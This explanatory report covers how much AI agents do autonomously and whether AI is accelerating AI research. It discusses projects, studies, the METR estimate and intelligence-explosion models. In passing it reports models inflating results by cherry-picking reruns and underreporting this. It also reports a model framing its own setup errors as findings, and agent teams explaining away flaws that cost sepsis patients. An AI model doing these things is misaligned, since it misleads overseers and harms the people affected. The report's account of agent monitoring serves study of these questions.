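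The grader that estimated how much work Anthropic's models do was itself Claude, an Anthropic model. It may overstate how often people "only supervise", particularly if the records include what Claude wrote but not the conversations in which staff told it what to try next. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would be a better check than having another copy of Claude do the grading.

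The jump from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change was. If more than 90% of the work is at the level of collaboration or above and Claude leads 26%, then around 65% is just one level below "leads". With so many tasks at that level, a modest improvement in the model, or in how much staff trust it, can move many of them up to "leads" within months. The next improvement could do the same, so the share could keep rising quickly.

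The percentage can't be converted into a time horizon, because it doesn't show how long the tasks were. Claude might lead thousands of two-hour jobs but no month-long ones. However, the percentage covers the messy work that METR's test mostly leaves out, and it reflects what people are willing to delegate as well as what the model can do.

Much of the supervision is automated too. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitoring program blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Other software reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. These figures cover the search for dangerous behaviour, and the staff who assigned the work presumably read far more of the results.

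## How do AI systems do when given whole projects?

METR's time horizons come from tasks that people designed as tests, with clear instructions and a way to score the answer. Companies and researchers have also begun to give AI systems whole projects. The results range from a year's worth of engineering done in 11 days to research papers that expert reviewers rejected.

### Rewriting software

The best-documented success is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how copies of Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days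 in May 2026. Up to 64 copies worked at once, and their tokens would have cost an ordinary customer about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude started on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went into making the new program pass Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number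 of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies kept disrupting one another's work by running commands that affected everyone's files, so Sumner banned those commands. Later they started writing long comments to excuse workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Sumner seems to have noticed these problems by watching, not because a copy asked for help. Amodei's "powerful AI" would need less supervision than this.

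The Rust version passed every test on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. It still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, mostly where similar-looking code behaves differently in Zig and Rust. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but Rust leaves it out of the released version, along with any useful code the programmer put inside it. Claude Code has run on the Rust port since June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to Willison's blog. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not neutral, but anyone can inspect the code.

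Finishing in 11 days instead of a year is 33 times faster, but the individual copies did not work 33 times faster than engineers. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days work nearly 17,000. The copies wrote 690 million tokens in total, or about 11 tokens a second each if all 64 ran throughout. That is slightly above Steinhardt's figure of 8.4 for human thought and far below the speed at which these models can write. The copies must have spent most of their time reading, running tests and waiting, or many of them were often idle.

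GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent took longer, about three and a half months, and came to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and said the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make the rewrite 3 to 7 times faster.

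Both estimates of how long people would have taken come from Sumner, who ran the project. Sumner also says that Bun's developers would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing crashes one by one. So AI made worthwhile a project that nobody would otherwise have started, rather than saving the developers a year.

### Mathematics and biology

Some of the other successes are discoveries. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the problem with 10,000 agents. The model found a singularity that develops from a well-behaved flow. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow such a singularity, which is a point where the fluid begins to move infinitely fast.

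No human team had solved the problem since the equations appeared in the 19th century. Brown University (2026) described in August how the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano was using AI to look for possible singularities in related equations. Gómez-Serrano warned that if AI found a candidate for Navier–Stokes itself, proving it correct could take years. But people were also making progress. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced joint work 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, so it is hard to know how long the problem would have stayed unsolved without OpenAI. Mathematicians also supplied the question, which they had stated precisely long before any model attempted it.

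It is less clear what people contributed to Anthropic's search for new enzymes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's October report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, says that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

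If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours show how fast agents can search once somebody knows where to look. Choosing where to look may be harder than searching. The project was also unfinished in early October, because nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out takes laboratory work.

Anthropic's work on protein binders allows a clearer comparison with people. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have usually needed months to design one for a new target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes 48-hour sessions in which Claude chose where on the target the protein should bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. People wrote a long prompt, supplied up to 12,500 hours of chip time (enough to run about 260 chips for the whole session) and then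 left the models to work.

| Project | Agents | Time taken | Agent-hours, at most | Human time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun | 64 | 11 days | 17,000 | About 6,000 hours |
| Enzyme search | About 950 | 21 hours | 20,000 | Unknown |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 | Unsolved for well over a century |

For Navier–Stokes, 880,000 agent-hours is the equivalent of 440 working years. These projects finished quickly largely because many agents worked side by side.

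### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose projects that no program could grade. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other studied how to detect when a model that analyses tables has received data unlike the data it was prepared for.

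Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering much better than people had predicted. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about the engineering beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

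The agents lacked judgement. They began with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent. One agent tried six signals from inside the table-reading model, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap".

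Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them regardless of the reviewers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they found nearly all the same failures.

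In a narrower test of invention, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new way of improving a model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and after the same amount of training time, the part that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

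Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance typically moves a score by one point between runs, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned this only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention it.

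SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a method that worked, and human researchers also spend large budgets on ideas that fail. The test doesn't show how a typical researcher would have done with the same resources and no internet access. The exaggeration is a more serious problem for autonomy, because a manager can plan around failures that are reported honestly, but someone has to check everything if successes may be inflated.

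Epoch AI also tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the output against a list of requirements for a human employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

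In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, because finding the error required looking at the experiment's setup.

Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

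The finding that no model met the standard on any task makes AI systems look less capable than they are. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that work. If every task that AI masters is removed, models will always fail all the tasks that remain.

### Why checking matters so much

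The agents that succeeded usually had a reliable way to find out when they were wrong. Bun's tests make more than a million checks. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds. The agents that wrote research papers had no comparably reliable way to find their errors.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose that an attempt is good enough with probability p, and that a checker accepts all good work but also a share f of the bad work. The share of accepted work that is really good is then

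p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

On a hard project, perhaps one attempt in 20 is good enough. If a checker lets through 20% of the bad attempts, only 21% of the work it accepts will be good. That rises to 98% if it lets through only one bad attempt in a thousand. With the stricter checker, a fast system can quickly make the 20 or so attempts it needs, on average, to get one that passes. Speed is much less useful with the lax checker, because most of the extra work it accepts will be bad.

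However, agents can fail even when they have a score to improve, as the models in Owen and Bye's test did. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents did well at improving a known measure, including one where they beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. Agents can make such improvements through many small changes that each take little computing to test. SDPO, by contrast, required a new idea, each test took a lot of chip time, and the scores were noisy enough to make a useless method look good. Such noise weakens Patel's argument that AI research will follow mathematics, since experimental results can mislead in ways that a checked proof cannot.

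In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both the AI reviewers and the agents whose work they reviewed also showed weak judgement. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and they repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, but they listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better experiments. A better reviewer would not have fixed this unless the agents had also abandoned days of work. Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one.

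In the successful projects, people had made the most important judgements before the agents started. Sumner decided that Bun should move to Rust and that the new version should copy the old one as closely as possible. Mathematicians had spent decades establishing that Navier–Stokes was worth solving. There is now strong evidence that AI can carry out such decisions, but much less that it can make them.

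### Why teams of agents check less

Large projects usually need many agents, which can make checking worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

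The program could not meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even a perfect choice of those 27 would bring the average cost to $1,445, which was too high to meet the cost goal. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss, and teams missed the goal for catching sepsis more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

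Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to someone else to help. Each programmer was responsible for one part, so often nobody ran the whole program on real data to see how many patients it missed. Agents that did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. This is partly because developers train agents to stay within their instructions.

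Neither telling agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on another, so the gap doesn't simply grow as models improve. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different job.

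The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun reviewed one another's work too, but their code had to pass tests of the entire program, and Sumner watched the whole process. A company that removes the person from such a project will need something else to oversee the work, especially when no test covers the whole result.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Part of the gap is closing quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's tasks than Fable 5.1 had about a month earlier, assuming the two rounds are comparable. OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. The remaining 18 points may be harder to gain than those 17 because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier requirements first. In research planning, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

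Newer models' attempts to invent SDPO are not a fair test, because their training data probably included the paper, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Models that have the right idea can therefore still fail at the engineering when a method is hard to get working, even though engineering looked like a strength in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

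The business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2 and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also found that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick finds these weaknesses harder to describe than the simple mistakes and invented facts of earlier systems, so they may also be harder for a supervisor to catch.

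Results from simulated office work are similarly mixed. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked nine-hour days and had to follow company rules while their duties changed. Fable 5.2 successfully completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day had the same, independent chance of failure, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time. Its failures are probably concentrated in the harder days, so that chance would be higher in an easy week and lower in a difficult one.

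## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI agents that write poor research papers on their own may still be very useful to human researchers. If they help enough, AI models will improve faster than before, and the better models will help more. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. It is usually much smaller than the labour uplift that Kwa estimated, because progress also depends on computing power.

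The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

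### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw measurements from each main stage of training and forecasts of a future model's results, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

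The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders normally date a model from its release, but staff may have been using it for months by then. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date the unreleased models from the day most employees got access. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try these models itself.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

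### What "twice as fast" means

Any single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI designed, therefore combines many benchmarks. It assumes that

score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting this formula to all the results at once puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

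In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong commenter dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If that relationship holds, an index rising twice as fast would mean that time horizons double in half the time.

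The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Capability also has no natural unit, so the number of points between two models depends partly on how the analyst spaces the tests between them. Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

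The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress.

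METR also drew on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, but some disagreed, and METR said 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, which Brinsa describes, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These estimates all use Anthropic's data, so they support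 one another less than they seem to.

### A jump, more chips or more people?

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the scores of the unreleased models continue to rise along the steeper line. This makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump, perhaps because it was an unusually large model, and that the underlying rate of progress might not have changed. Mowshowitz accepts that someone could defend that view using only the public models. Including the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

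A jump and a faster rate could both be real. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fitted well if the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster period ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x. That is a reasonable reading of a few noisy scores, and it is well within METR's range.

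METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders cannot see the data METR had on this, but its access to that data is a good reason to take its confidence seriously.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counted two mentions of it among the 11 researchers METR quoted. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so the earlier rate already reflects a growing staff. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic started hiring faster or hiring better people.

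Perhaps the most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic caught up with an advance OpenAI had made earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. In this account, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks why they should get the credit for Anthropic's.

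The public data can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a lasting increase in the rate of progress. But METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation for 2026.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in starting the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it. As a possible explanation, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

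The rest of the argument is mostly secret because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share, and one of them favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

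The 80% is therefore a subjective estimate by people who saw much better evidence than the public has. Lifland and colleagues combine it with the factor of two to estimate that AI alone caused an acceleration by a factor of 1.7. That matches 2^0.8 (about 1.74), which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. If nostalgebraist is right, AI's contribution could be much smaller.

### OpenAI's training record

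*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), publishes a different measure of progress, the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

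OpenAI tested models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI averaged over tokens in the usual way, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

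*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

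This doesn't mean that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, based mostly on public information. After failing to scale up pretraining for two years, OpenAI finished a model known as Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could apply the delayed improvements and use computing power that had been available for some time.

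If this is right, the old rate was unusually low and the new one is unusually high. Between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 over roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average. Some of the remaining increase may be due to AI, but we can't tell how much from the loss record alone.

The capabilities of finished models have not shown a sevenfold acceleration either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend but the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect their scores on difficult tasks but not their loss. It presents this as a hypothesis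 and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make great progress in reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. AECI reflects both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it is the better measure of overall progress, despite its arbitrary scale.

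OpenAI has also published figures on how much its researchers spend on coding agents. As dprkay reads the company's chart, spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. By then, a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending $7,500 a day, or almost $2 million over a working year. These figures are probably based on the prices customers pay, and dprkay guesses that the real cost might be a tenth as much. If spending kept doubling every 36 days, it would rise about a thousandfold in a year, so this growth can't last long unless tokens become much cheaper.

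Rising spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it is a poor measure of what they get for the money. In the OpenAI figures that Naam examined, the number of experiments grew far more slowly than the number of tokens.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra explains why in three steps.

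First, a model's capability depends on both training compute and better software, such as more efficient training methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute's contribution stays the same, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Second, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

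Cotra estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9 from the first two steps, allowing for uncertainty, and raises this to about 10 because of the third. An uplift of 10 means the same as if a researcher could do everything ten times faster, including reading, talking and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

Leaving out the third step, Cotra's simple model with equal shares gives

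research acceleration = (1 + √(labour uplift)) ÷ 2

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate from the amount of code Anthropic wrote | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview | 1.5 |
| 9 | What a doubling of progress requires | 2.0 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 2.2 |
| 100 | Illustration | 5.5 |

The staff polls agree surprisingly well with Cotra's figure of 10, but they are weak evidence. Employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

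METR had already criticised a more formal Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. METR said the survey had too few respondents, poor framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had further reason to doubt the survey because developers in its own first trial thought AI had speeded them up when it had slowed them down.

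Anthropic's fourfold figure has met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as giving every technical employee four hours of work time for each actual hour. The essay judges this very unlikely, and its full title says the writer would "radically shorten" their timelines if it were true. Anthropic itself calls another of its figures, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

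Kwa's estimate of 2.5 implies an acceleration of only 1.3, at the bottom of the range that METR considers unsurprising. The two estimates may still be compatible, because Kwa used figures for the second quarter of 2026, when staff had weaker models than in October, and assumed that AI helps only with code. But with Cotra's method, small differences in estimates of progress become large differences in estimates of labour. An acceleration of 1.3 requires an uplift of 2.6, while an acceleration of 3 requires 25, so the agreement between 10 and 12 could easily be luck.

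### Why two is compatible with hundreds

The factor of two measures how quickly a company's models improve while people still run the research. The tens or hundreds in the forecasts mostly refer to how fast an AI system thinks or works. In *AI 2027*, copies that think 30 times faster than people only double the pace of overall progress. AI that isn't so fast could also double the pace of research by being cheap, plentiful or good at coding. A measured factor of two is therefore not evidence for or against very fast AI systems.

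Even a hundredfold increase in research labour would make progress only 5.5 times faster in Cotra's simple model, because training compute would grow no faster than before and experiments would still take up chips. Progress could be faster if AI helped researchers learn more from each experiment or obtain more computing power. But anyone who expects AI capabilities to improve 100 times faster has to explain how AI will overcome shortages of both computing power and researchers.

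The measured acceleration is also little evidence of autonomy. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. For now, most of the gain seems to come from people using AI, which is consistent with Claude leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work.

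AECI also measures coding and mathematics more than research judgement. METR warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are hard to specify or grade. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on several measures, but thought it might be weaker where answers are harder to verify. If models are improving twice as fast as before at tasks with clear answers but no faster at choosing research questions, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the index suggests.

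Still, a factor of two was more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In forecasts made less than three months before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

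*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Scores over the next year should help show how much of the acceleration AI has caused. If Anthropic only caught up with OpenAI's earlier advance, its progress should continue at about the present rate. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better models should make progress even faster, unless a shortage of computing power or good ideas cancels the gain.

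## How do forecasters arrive at full autonomy by 2027 or 2028?

Most forecasters who expect full autonomy by 2027 or 2028 think AI will help build its own successors, with each generation doing more of the work. Progress would then keep speeding up unless the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's contribution. To put a date on full autonomy, forecasters have to estimate how much AI already helps, how quickly that help is growing, and how much more progress is needed.

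### When does AI research speed itself up?

Eth and Davidson set out a simple model of this feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that its owner gets no more chips. Further progress then has to come from software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and model design. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking.

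Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair will write them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they will need three months, and progress slows down.

The model captures this difference in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are there to do it. So

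length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 days |
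| 1 | The same time | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | 84 days |
| 4 | 0.59 times as long | 30, 18, 11, 6, 4 | 69 days |

With r = 2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into 102 days. Infinite progress is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached the best that fixed chips allow. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Even with r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the recent growth of the most powerful systems. That growth also relied on more chips and more spending.

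The 30 days are a guess. In 2025, Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months with people doing the research, and that a huge workforce of AI systems might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

### How large is r?

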